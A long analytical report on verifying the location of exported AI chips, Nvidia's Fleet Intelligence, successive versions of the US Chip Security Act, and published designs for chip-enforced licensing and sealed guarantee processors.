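The choice between 100 km (fiber speed) and 150 km (vacuum speed) per millisecond of round-trip time can decide whether a chip's location is verified. In an example from IAPS, a GPU in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At fiber speed, the GPU can be at most 933 km away, which rules out China. At vacuum speed, the limit is about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. IAPS expects that with the vacuum speed, chips that are where their owners say they are might fail to prove it more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this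 case.

### Adding delay and removing it

The company can easily delay a reply, for example by sending it through a distant city. A delay only enlarges the circle within which the GPU could be, so it cannot make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that if the replies are so late that the GPU could be anywhere on Earth, that is suspicious in itself.

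Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than the physical minimum, and a chip's owner can remove some of the excess delay by leasing *dark fiber*, spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) and *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply, which sells location technology, both argue that an attacker can add delay but never remove it. This is true only of the physical minimum.

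Whether this helps the owner depends on how the regulator converts time into distance. In the unsigned design, the landmarks would be calibrated by timing messages between them. Suppose these timings show that traffic around Singapore rarely covers more than 70 km per millisecond of round trip. Using 70 instead of 100 in the formula shrinks the circles, so the regulator can clear more honest owners. But a GPU in Shenzhen with a private line might respond in 28 milliseconds. The regulator would then calculate a distance of at most 1,960 km and wrongly rule out Shenzhen.

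A strict time limit avoids this mistake. If the regulator accepts only replies that arrive within 5 milliseconds, a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass the check even over a private line, because a signal traveling through a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds to get there and back.

Strict limits are harder to apply near borders. Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are only about 100 km apart, which adds one millisecond to a signal's round trip. IAPS estimates that a strand of dark fiber between them would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which the owner of a large cluster could probably afford.

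An attacker can also delay the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delays moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Such delays work against methods that estimate the most likely position, but not against a check that only tests whether the GPU is close to one particular landmark.

### Why the GPU itself has to sign

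The landmark requires each answer to be signed with a key that exists only inside GPU 612. Otherwise, the company could leave a laptop in Johor to answer in its place. The laptop could still forward each message to Shenzhen and return the GPU's signed answer, but the round trip would take far more than 5 milliseconds.

The GPU does not talk to the landmark directly, because the server's CPU passes the messages on. Under the unsigned design, the CPU should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed and never create them itself. If the GPU instead signed one report at the beginning and the CPU answered the timed messages, the company could put the CPU in Johor and the GPUs in Shenzhen. The CPU would fetch a genuine report over the internet, however long that took, and then answer each timed message within 2 milliseconds. TEE.fail describes a similar trick, in which the researchers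 passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own. To prevent such substitutions, the GPU has to authenticate every timed reply.

Each millisecond the GPU spends on a signature adds 100 km to the circle's radius. Some security chips are far too slow for this. The TPMs that Sakurai criticized need 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, which adds at least 30,000 km, more than the distance between any two points on Earth. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who found a way to make the GPU sign faster could then move it 100 km farther away, undetected, for every millisecond saved.

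An extracted key defeats the method completely. A laptop in Johor with a copy of GPU 612's key could sign the replies, making the H100 appear to be near the landmark. Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip and difficult to remove, so an attacker would need highly specialized tools. The company would also have to repeat the extraction for each of its 1,024 GPUs, because each has its own key. This makes the attack expensive, but a state might still consider it worthwhile.

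*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. In small tests, the prototype recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. These tests do not show whether the method would work across thousands of GPUs, or whether an attacker could record and imitate a fingerprint.

Attackers can also target the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted an estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would improve accuracy there, but Chinese agents could gain physical access to them.

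### Tests and accuracy

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on H100s and gives no error measurements. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration on these chips. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can answer signed, timed messages, but weak evidence about how the method would perform against an owner trying to cheat.

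Estimates of accuracy vary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay in optical fiber, so achieving this accuracy would require a very close landmark and a very steady connection. Even then, a regulator could not reliably tell a data center in Johor from one in Singapore.

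The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports location checks, says they are accurate to about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles and concludes that this ensures "near perfect country-level accuracy". That seems too optimistic for border regions, because half the estimates are off by more than the median. The 60-mile figure probably comes from the same research as the median error of under 100 km in the unsigned design. That research used 80 landmarks to locate computers across Europe, where internet connections are dense, so results in Southeast Asia could be worse.

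Cost is a smaller obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to detect smuggling and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is more but still small for Nvidia.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. It presented the software as a way to keep GPUs healthy and use them efficiently, and stressed that its GPUs had no kill switches or hardware tracking. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, based on a Reuters report, described how the software could also infer which country a GPU was in by measuring the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers.

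Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, dates the post introducing it to May. According to that post, the service is free. The customer installs an *agent*, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. The data covers the server, its GPUs, the NVLink connections and the network, including power use, temperature, utilization and errors. The agent cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends.

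Fleet Intelligence also runs an attestation check through Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, once a day or on request. The agent monitors Hopper GPUs too, but the check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, perhaps because the H100, a Hopper GPU, needs confidential mode to produce a report.

Nvidia's introductory post doesn't explain how the service determines location. It mentions "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same site, but doesn't mention timed messages. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses data from the servers and communication delays. Outsiders cannot judge how easily an owner could fool the service unless they know where Nvidia's landmarks are, what time limit applies and whether the GPU signs each timed reply.

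Nvidia soon made the software less voluntary. In early November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for *neoclouds* (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to check GPUs at customers' sites after delivery.

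Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than four times that number into China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which GPU models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

### Silence from a GPU

The company with 1,024 H100s would not have to install Fleet Intelligence, because it trains its own models and does not rent out GPUs. If it did install the agent, the company could stop it at any time. The GPUs would keep computing, but Nvidia would receive no more data from them.

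Missing messages are hard to interpret because a GPU may stop sending them when it is broken, when someone has unplugged a network cable or when it is being shipped to China. New GPUs also send no messages until someone installs them, so timed messages cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. The company might also send false data rather than none. The agent's code is public, and attestation of the GPU does not cover programs on the CPU, so the company could write a version of the agent that reports invented temperatures and workloads.

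Nvidia can still punish an owner for not reporting by refusing to sell it more GPUs. This could be effective against a cloud company that wants to grow. A manager at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. The penalty would be less effective against a smuggler who already has enough GPUs or who buys through a new front company each time.

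Inspectors could follow up on a GPU that does not respond, but they can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Requiring a signed reply from each GPU would have exposed the replicas immediately.

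Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick GPUs at random from a register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This check would not require an agent or a visit. If an owner could not produce a selected GPU by the deadline, BIS would have grounds to investigate.

All these methods show a regulator where a GPU is, but not what it is doing or who is using it. A Chinese developer could rent GPUs in Johor over the internet, and the GPUs would pass every location check. Similarly, the keyholders would learn that the 1,024 H100s were still in the declared building, where inspectors could visit them, but not whether a forbidden training run was under way.

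### Making location a condition for running

To turn a location check into a restriction, the chip has to stop or slow down when it has not passed one recently. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printers that work only with ink cartridges from their own region. For GPU 612, it could work like this:

1. The GPU generates a nonce and sends it to the landmark in Singapore.
2. The landmark times a signed reply from the GPU. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the landmark signs a permit that contains the nonce and the GPU's identity.
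3. The GPU checks the permit with a public key fixed in the chip and adds to its allowance of computation.
4. When the allowance runs out, the GPU stops until it receives a new permit.

The owner would no longer gain anything by stopping the agent or unplugging the cable. IAPS notes that a region-locked chip might need a reliable clock to measure the time since it last passed a location check, but counting operations instead, as in Petrie's design, would remove that need. The H100 can sign a reply, but Nvidia has announced nothing like the last two steps, and owners of existing H100s could very probably decline an update that added them.

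The permit in this design is nearly the same as a keyholder's approval, so the five keyholders could make passing the location check one of their conditions for signing a license. Each keyholder could also run its own landmark near the cluster, so that no single keyholder could falsely clear a smuggled GPU.

False alarms would do much more harm if the check controlled the chip, because a late reply could interrupt a training run, whereas a check that only informs a regulator can be repeated. If each GPU had a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing a check, independently of the others, at least one of the 1,024 would fail in about 64% of rounds. The chips would have to be allowed to keep running through several failed attempts, which would also let a smuggler do some computing. The unsigned design would allow throttling or shutdown only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security, and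 suggests that future chips may need better protection against tampering first.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification for exported AI chips. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill states that it should not be interpreted as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

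## Laws and industry positions on chip security, 2024 to 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the first version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also required the department to study, among other things, ways of altering chips that smugglers had acquired. Over the next 13 months, later versions doubled the deadline, let owners comply without any new feature in the chip, and dropped that part of the study.

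### From location checks to audits

The May 2025 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* covered advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It required a location-verification mechanism in these products before anyone could export them or transfer them abroad. It also required exporters to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would provide much of the register a regulator would need to connect an attestation report with an owner.

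A House draft dated July 15, 2025, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, extended the deadline to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. Under the new wording, an annual inspection can secure a chip that has no new features.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), was for a mechanism to show whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", a term that covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The mechanism no longer had to show where the chip was. This suits the available technology better, because a timed message can show that a chip is not in Shenzhen but cannot confirm that it is in Johor.

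In June 2026, Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill, under the title *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The table compares the four texts.

| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | What the mechanism must show | Listed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | The chip's location | None |
| July 2025 draft | One year | The chip's location | Audits or inventories, company certifications, timed messages, or others that Commerce accepts |
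| March 2026 committee version | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Audits or inventories, timed messages and other options |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | The same as in March | The same four kinds as in July 2025 |

The June amendment uses the word "attestations" for company certifications, which are promises from a company rather than signed reports from a chip. The company must be based in the US, belong to a US company or be one that the Commerce Secretary trusts. A US company must also show that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. If the company with 1,024 H100s were American and ran them in Johor, it might be able to comply by vouching for itself. Self-certification is a reasonable defense against smuggling, because a developer rarely wants to lose its own GPUs, but it would not restrain the developer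 itself.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The objection is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations. The June amendment lets Commerce accept any method that gives "significant confidence", and the random summons to a consulate that Avellar and Grunewald propose could qualify.

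The March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce will make in a report to Congress, due after 210 days. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with yearly inventories if it recommended them. Commerce would have to propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year, so a law signed in December 2026 would take full effect around the end of 2027.

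### The study of further mechanisms

The May 2025 bill also ordered a second round of requirements. Commerce had a year to study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally. If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, it had to require that mechanism within two more years.

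Within about three years, the US could have required exported GPUs to produce evidence of the jobs they run, or to slow down after a theft. Either would have been a step toward a three-of-five rule. Keyholders need some way to tell whether the chips are working on the run they approved, which evidence of jobs could provide, and a chip that slows down after a theft has some form of enforcement built in.

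The July 2025 draft appears to strike out both subjects, and the June 2026 amendment mentions neither, so the committee's March 2026 version probably lacks them too. Commerce could still examine workload verification under the general heading of "any other method" that prevents unauthorized use. But under the June amendment, Commerce would have two years for the first study of improvements and then "may" require them, where the May bill used "shall". Any such requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

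Every version of the study has kept a useful requirement that Commerce estimate what it would cost to disable or bypass these mechanisms on a large number of chips. Anyone designing a stronger mechanism would want that figure, because a mechanism offers little protection if defeating it costs less than the chips it protects.

Under the June amendment, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location features that need physical changes to the hardware. But this wording does not clearly forbid the Secretary from asking for such features under other powers, and the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. A future Secretary could try to make an off-switch a condition of an export license, though a chip maker could fairly argue that Congress did not intend this.

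### The route through the defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the Chip Security Act to that year's bill. The attempt failed, and the Act was still in committee in March 2026.

The second attempt began in the House, with Huizenga's amendment of June 2026. A July 2026 news article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, reported that the Senate's version would include the Act and two companion bills: the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. All three bills faced significant opposition from the technology industry. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported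 that spying allegations involving Nvidia had improved the bills' prospects.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Politico described this as his first signal of support, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Also on December 3, the Senate majority leader took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a measure to keep the government open after December 11, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

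House Republicans published the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* on December 8, when both chambers still had to vote on it. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the bill would require Commerce to refuse licenses for the most advanced chips to companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It would also limit shipments of certain chips to China to half the volume shipped to customers in the US. The article does not mention the Chip Security Act. The evidence that the bill includes that act is the December 3 agreement, and the act's final wording may differ from the June amendment.

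A volume limit makes location checks more important because it counts only legal shipments. GPUs smuggled into China come on top of the permitted half.

### The executive branch and remote access

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting AI chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. In August, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that officials had discussed software or physical changes to chips to track their location better.

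The Act's sponsors present it as a way to carry out that plan, in statements collected by Capitol Releases. However, the plan recommends only exploring location features, not requiring them, and by mid-July 2026 the administration had not publicly taken a position on the three bills.

Even a perfect location check cannot detect a Chinese developer who rents GPUs in Johor over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed this problem in a rule on remote access in November 2026, and the AI Overwatch Act also has language on Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centers. Enforcing such restrictions depends on knowing who the tenant is. Neither a timed message nor an attestation report identifies the tenant, and confidential computing can hide what the tenant is doing. The cloud company's customer records are therefore likely to matter more for enforcement than any feature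 of the chip.

### Smuggling and feasibility

Supporters of the Act mainly cite smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that the US needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". The committee voted on the bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case made the bill more urgent. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

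In its *Action Alert* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action also urged members of Congress to vote for the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The bill's May 2025 text gives a second argument, that better detection would let the US relax its export rules and send larger shipments to friendly countries. Relaxed rules could increase chip makers' sales, although most of them oppose the bill.

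The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

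Foster wants the bill to pass, so this secondhand report deserves some caution. But Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that cloud companies outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their GPUs' locations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible. The Act also permits audits and inventories, which are not new either.

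The objection's stronger point is that location checks are untested. Nobody has published a large trial in which well-funded, motivated owners tried to cheat one. The law's one-year deadline leaves little time for such a trial, although Commerce could begin with audits and add timed messages later.

The cost to industry is also uncertain. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's version would require about ten more employees at the export control agency and cost the government $12 million through 2031. The employees would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people with those duties could not also inspect data centers worldwide, so exporters or their customers would presumably pay for any audits.

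The budget office estimated that the Act's mandate would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That estimate excludes tracking costs such as new firmware, landmarks and inspections. Export licenses are not a right, so the office does not count the conditions attached to them as mandates. It counted only what companies that do not need a license would spend on supplying information.

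### Kill switches, back doors and the H20

Two weeks after the July 2025 draft, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked the company to explain alleged security risks from back doors. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

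Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors through which anyone could access or control them. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that Nvidia should not build back doors or kill switches into its chips, even at a government's request. His main reason was that a hidden control built into every chip would be a weakness that criminals and hostile states could look for and that the chips' owners could not remove.

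Reber cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypted telephones. The government kept a way to decrypt the calls, and researchers soon found serious flaws in the design. The precedent shows that experts working for a government can get such a mechanism wrong. But the Clipper chip exposed secrets, while an off-switch would affect whether a chip works, so an attacker who took it over could stop hospitals' and banks' computers without learning anything about their data.

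Location checks carry less risk than an off-switch because the GPU only has to sign a random number, and an attacker who took over a landmark could not use it to stop any GPU. But new firmware can have flaws, and a government record of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would attract spies. Lawmakers have partly addressed these concerns. Every version of the study includes the danger of "new vulnerabilities", and the July 2025 draft added that the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 amendment weakened this to "meaningfully undermine".

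Reber accepted optional software that lets owners monitor or disable their own devices, like the services that find a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence began as software of this kind. It is still not a kill switch, but Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies makes it less optional.

A suspicious government cannot confirm Nvidia's denial of back doors and kill switches by reading the company's firmware, because the firmware is encrypted. A GPU without a kill switch today could also gain one through an update, if its owner installed it. However, the Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia would risk a great deal of business by lying.

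The keyholders of the 1,024 GPUs would face the same suspicion. An open design such as Caliptra would address part of it. Splitting control among five keyholders would address another part, because a single stolen key could no longer stop or start every chip. However, a flaw in the checking code could still let an attacker bypass all five at once.

Beijing later objected more broadly. In July 2026, as the three bills moved toward inclusion in the Senate's defense bill, it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

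### Who would decide

All versions of the Act give the main decisions to one official, the US Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would choose the acceptable mechanisms, keep the register and decide whether to demand improvements. Under the June amendment, the Secretary would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but would not need their consent. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and several other conditions were met. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed justification, but it would have to pass a new law to stop the waiver.

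The AI Overwatch Act comes slightly closer to shared approval. Faisal reports that it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for some advanced chips. Two bodies would then have a say, although both belong to the same government. The sale would presumably go ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas a chip that required shared approval would not run until enough parties had signed. Neither body could stop the chips from computing once the customer had them.

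The June amendment exempts chips in the United States, so the company with 1,024 H100s would need no location check if its cluster were in Texas. In Johor, new GPUs would need a mechanism that Commerce accepts, but the company could train any model it liked as long as it kept the GPUs out of forbidden countries. The independent auditor, the second country's regulator and the international body would have no vote and no right to see Commerce's register. To get those rights, they would need a separate agreement and chips that could enforce it.

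## Designs for rules enforced on the chip

Researchers have published several designs for accelerators that stop working without outside approval. The simplest is a firmware update for GPUs already sold, and the most ambitious seals each accelerator in a box with a second processor that monitors it.

The Commerce Department had asked for technical ways to support its export controls. Two 2024 reports, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, introduced policymakers to the basic idea by proposing *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date signed license. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose license runs out drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 1,024 H100s would then do the work of about ten, enough for small jobs but not for a large training run. But an owner of 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000.

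### A license check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that needs no new hardware. The license is a small signed file with a chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The sample license grants 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so this would last about a week. The chip would use its licenses as follows:

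1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a license in the chip's memory. The license must name this chip, have a higher number than any license used before and carry the regulator's valid signature.
2. If there is no such license, the chip refuses to compute and asks for one.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records its number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
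4. Each cycle lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Counting cycles is crude but hard to evade because, unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, it treats all work alike. The disadvantage is that even the smallest job uses some of the allowance. Keyholders who wanted to exempt small jobs would have to issue small allowances automatically.

Recording the used license numbers is difficult. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner could copy its contents before using a license and restore them afterward. Fuses would work, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license burned one bit, weekly licenses would use up 100 bits in less than two years. The chip could instead send out a nonce each time it starts and wait for a license that contains it.

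Petrie also suggests that the chip could require signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved list. A three-of-five rule would fit this design with few changes. But the regulators' public keys would be in firmware that Nvidia signs, so Nvidia could replace them, and an owner could try to bypass the signature check with a voltage attack.

The design also needs rollback protection. Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has it, but the brief describes this protection only for the GPU's board firmware, not for the GSP firmware.

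### Thousands of locks on one chip

If an accelerator relies on a single check, an attacker only has to defeat that one. Petrie's later design for embedded off-switches would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance. It also contains a small circuit that the accelerator needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. When the block's allowance runs out, that circuit stops working and the chip's results become useless.

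A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with the H100's 80 billion. But each block produces its own nonce and needs its own license, so with 1,000 blocks per chip, one renewal for 1,024 GPUs would take about a million licenses.

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to bypass "every single security block" without damaging the chip. This would reverse the usual situation, in which an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack had an independent 99.9% chance of bypassing each block, it would bypass all 10,000 blocks on a chip only about once in 22,000 attempts.

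But an attacker may not need to disable every block. Elsewhere in the same paper, Petrie writes that the attacker would have to disable the majority. The number depends on where the blocks are. If a locked block sits on a path that all data takes, the whole chip is useless. If it controls one of many identical arithmetic units, the attacker can give up that unit and use the rest, much as Nvidia repairs some GPUs by switching off faulty memory channels. Designers would therefore need to put blocks on shared paths, and auditors would need to check the layout for routes around them.

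The blocks may also fail together, because ten thousand copies of one circuit share every design flaw. A trick that biases one random number generator may work on all of them, and a back door in the master design would appear in every block. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some with a different signature method and some with no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and each license would have to contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licenses, the owner would have seen up to half of the secret. To forge another license, the owner would still have to guess about 25 bits, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

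None of this helps if someone steals the signing key. The thief could sign licenses for every block with the matching public key. The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it in chips already made. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring a quorum for each signature.

### A second processor in a sealed box

An off-switch limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules. One or more accelerators would share a sealed enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small computer that monitors their work and checks it against the rules. The guarantee processor's design would be published. Petrie and colleagues, whose report the British research agency ARIA commissioned, credit the original concept to their coauthor David "davidad" Dalrymple.

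*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several places for this processor. The GPU's own management cores have excellent access to its data, but outsiders cannot easily audit them. The network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, is the most promising part for an outside team to modify. Operators can already swap in cards from other manufacturers.

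In the *interlock* version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. The keyholders could limit a run to the 1,024 GPUs they had listed, without trusting the GPUs' own reports about where they sent data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

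However, NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server does not pass through the network card. An interlock on the card would therefore have to treat the whole server as one unit, and the enclosure would have to surround the server. Ansari adds that a lone guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that the published designs do not address how much it would slow the accelerator.

The enclosure has to withstand an owner with plenty of time and privacy. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a *tamper-responding* one acts as soon as it detects tampering. For example, it can detect a cut through a fine mesh of wires in its walls because the mesh's electrical resistance changes. The enclosure could then erase its keys, or destroy the accelerator with a burst of high voltage or a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. A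 tamper-responding enclosure needs a battery so that an attacker can't disable it by unplugging it first.

IBM and Private Machines sell small security modules with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance. Nobody has publicly broken the current modules, although an older IBM one was broken. Accelerators are harder to seal because air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall to remove their heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a B200. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. They still think states could probably defeat today's best enclosures.

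Repairs and false alarms are also problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its GPU once a century on average, the company would lose about ten of its 1,024 GPUs every year.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could detect a large training run split into small jobs, by keeping track of all the computation that could have influenced a piece of data:

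1. Each accelerator restarts, which clears its memory. Its interlock chooses a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations that its own accelerator performs.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every contributing accelerator with its count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.

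In their example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

Both logs now add up to 3,000, the correct total. If the interlocks kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The logs are small enough to send with the data. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for 1,024 GPUs would be about 29 kilobytes, and one for a million accelerators about 30 megabytes.

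The company could still try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model, resetting every GPU's count to zero and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock would hash all incoming data. It would accept a large amount only if an auditor had vouched for data with that hash, or if someone had registered the hash months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a company would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs. The delay would also hinder honest developers who train on fresh data, unless an auditor could approve the data quickly.

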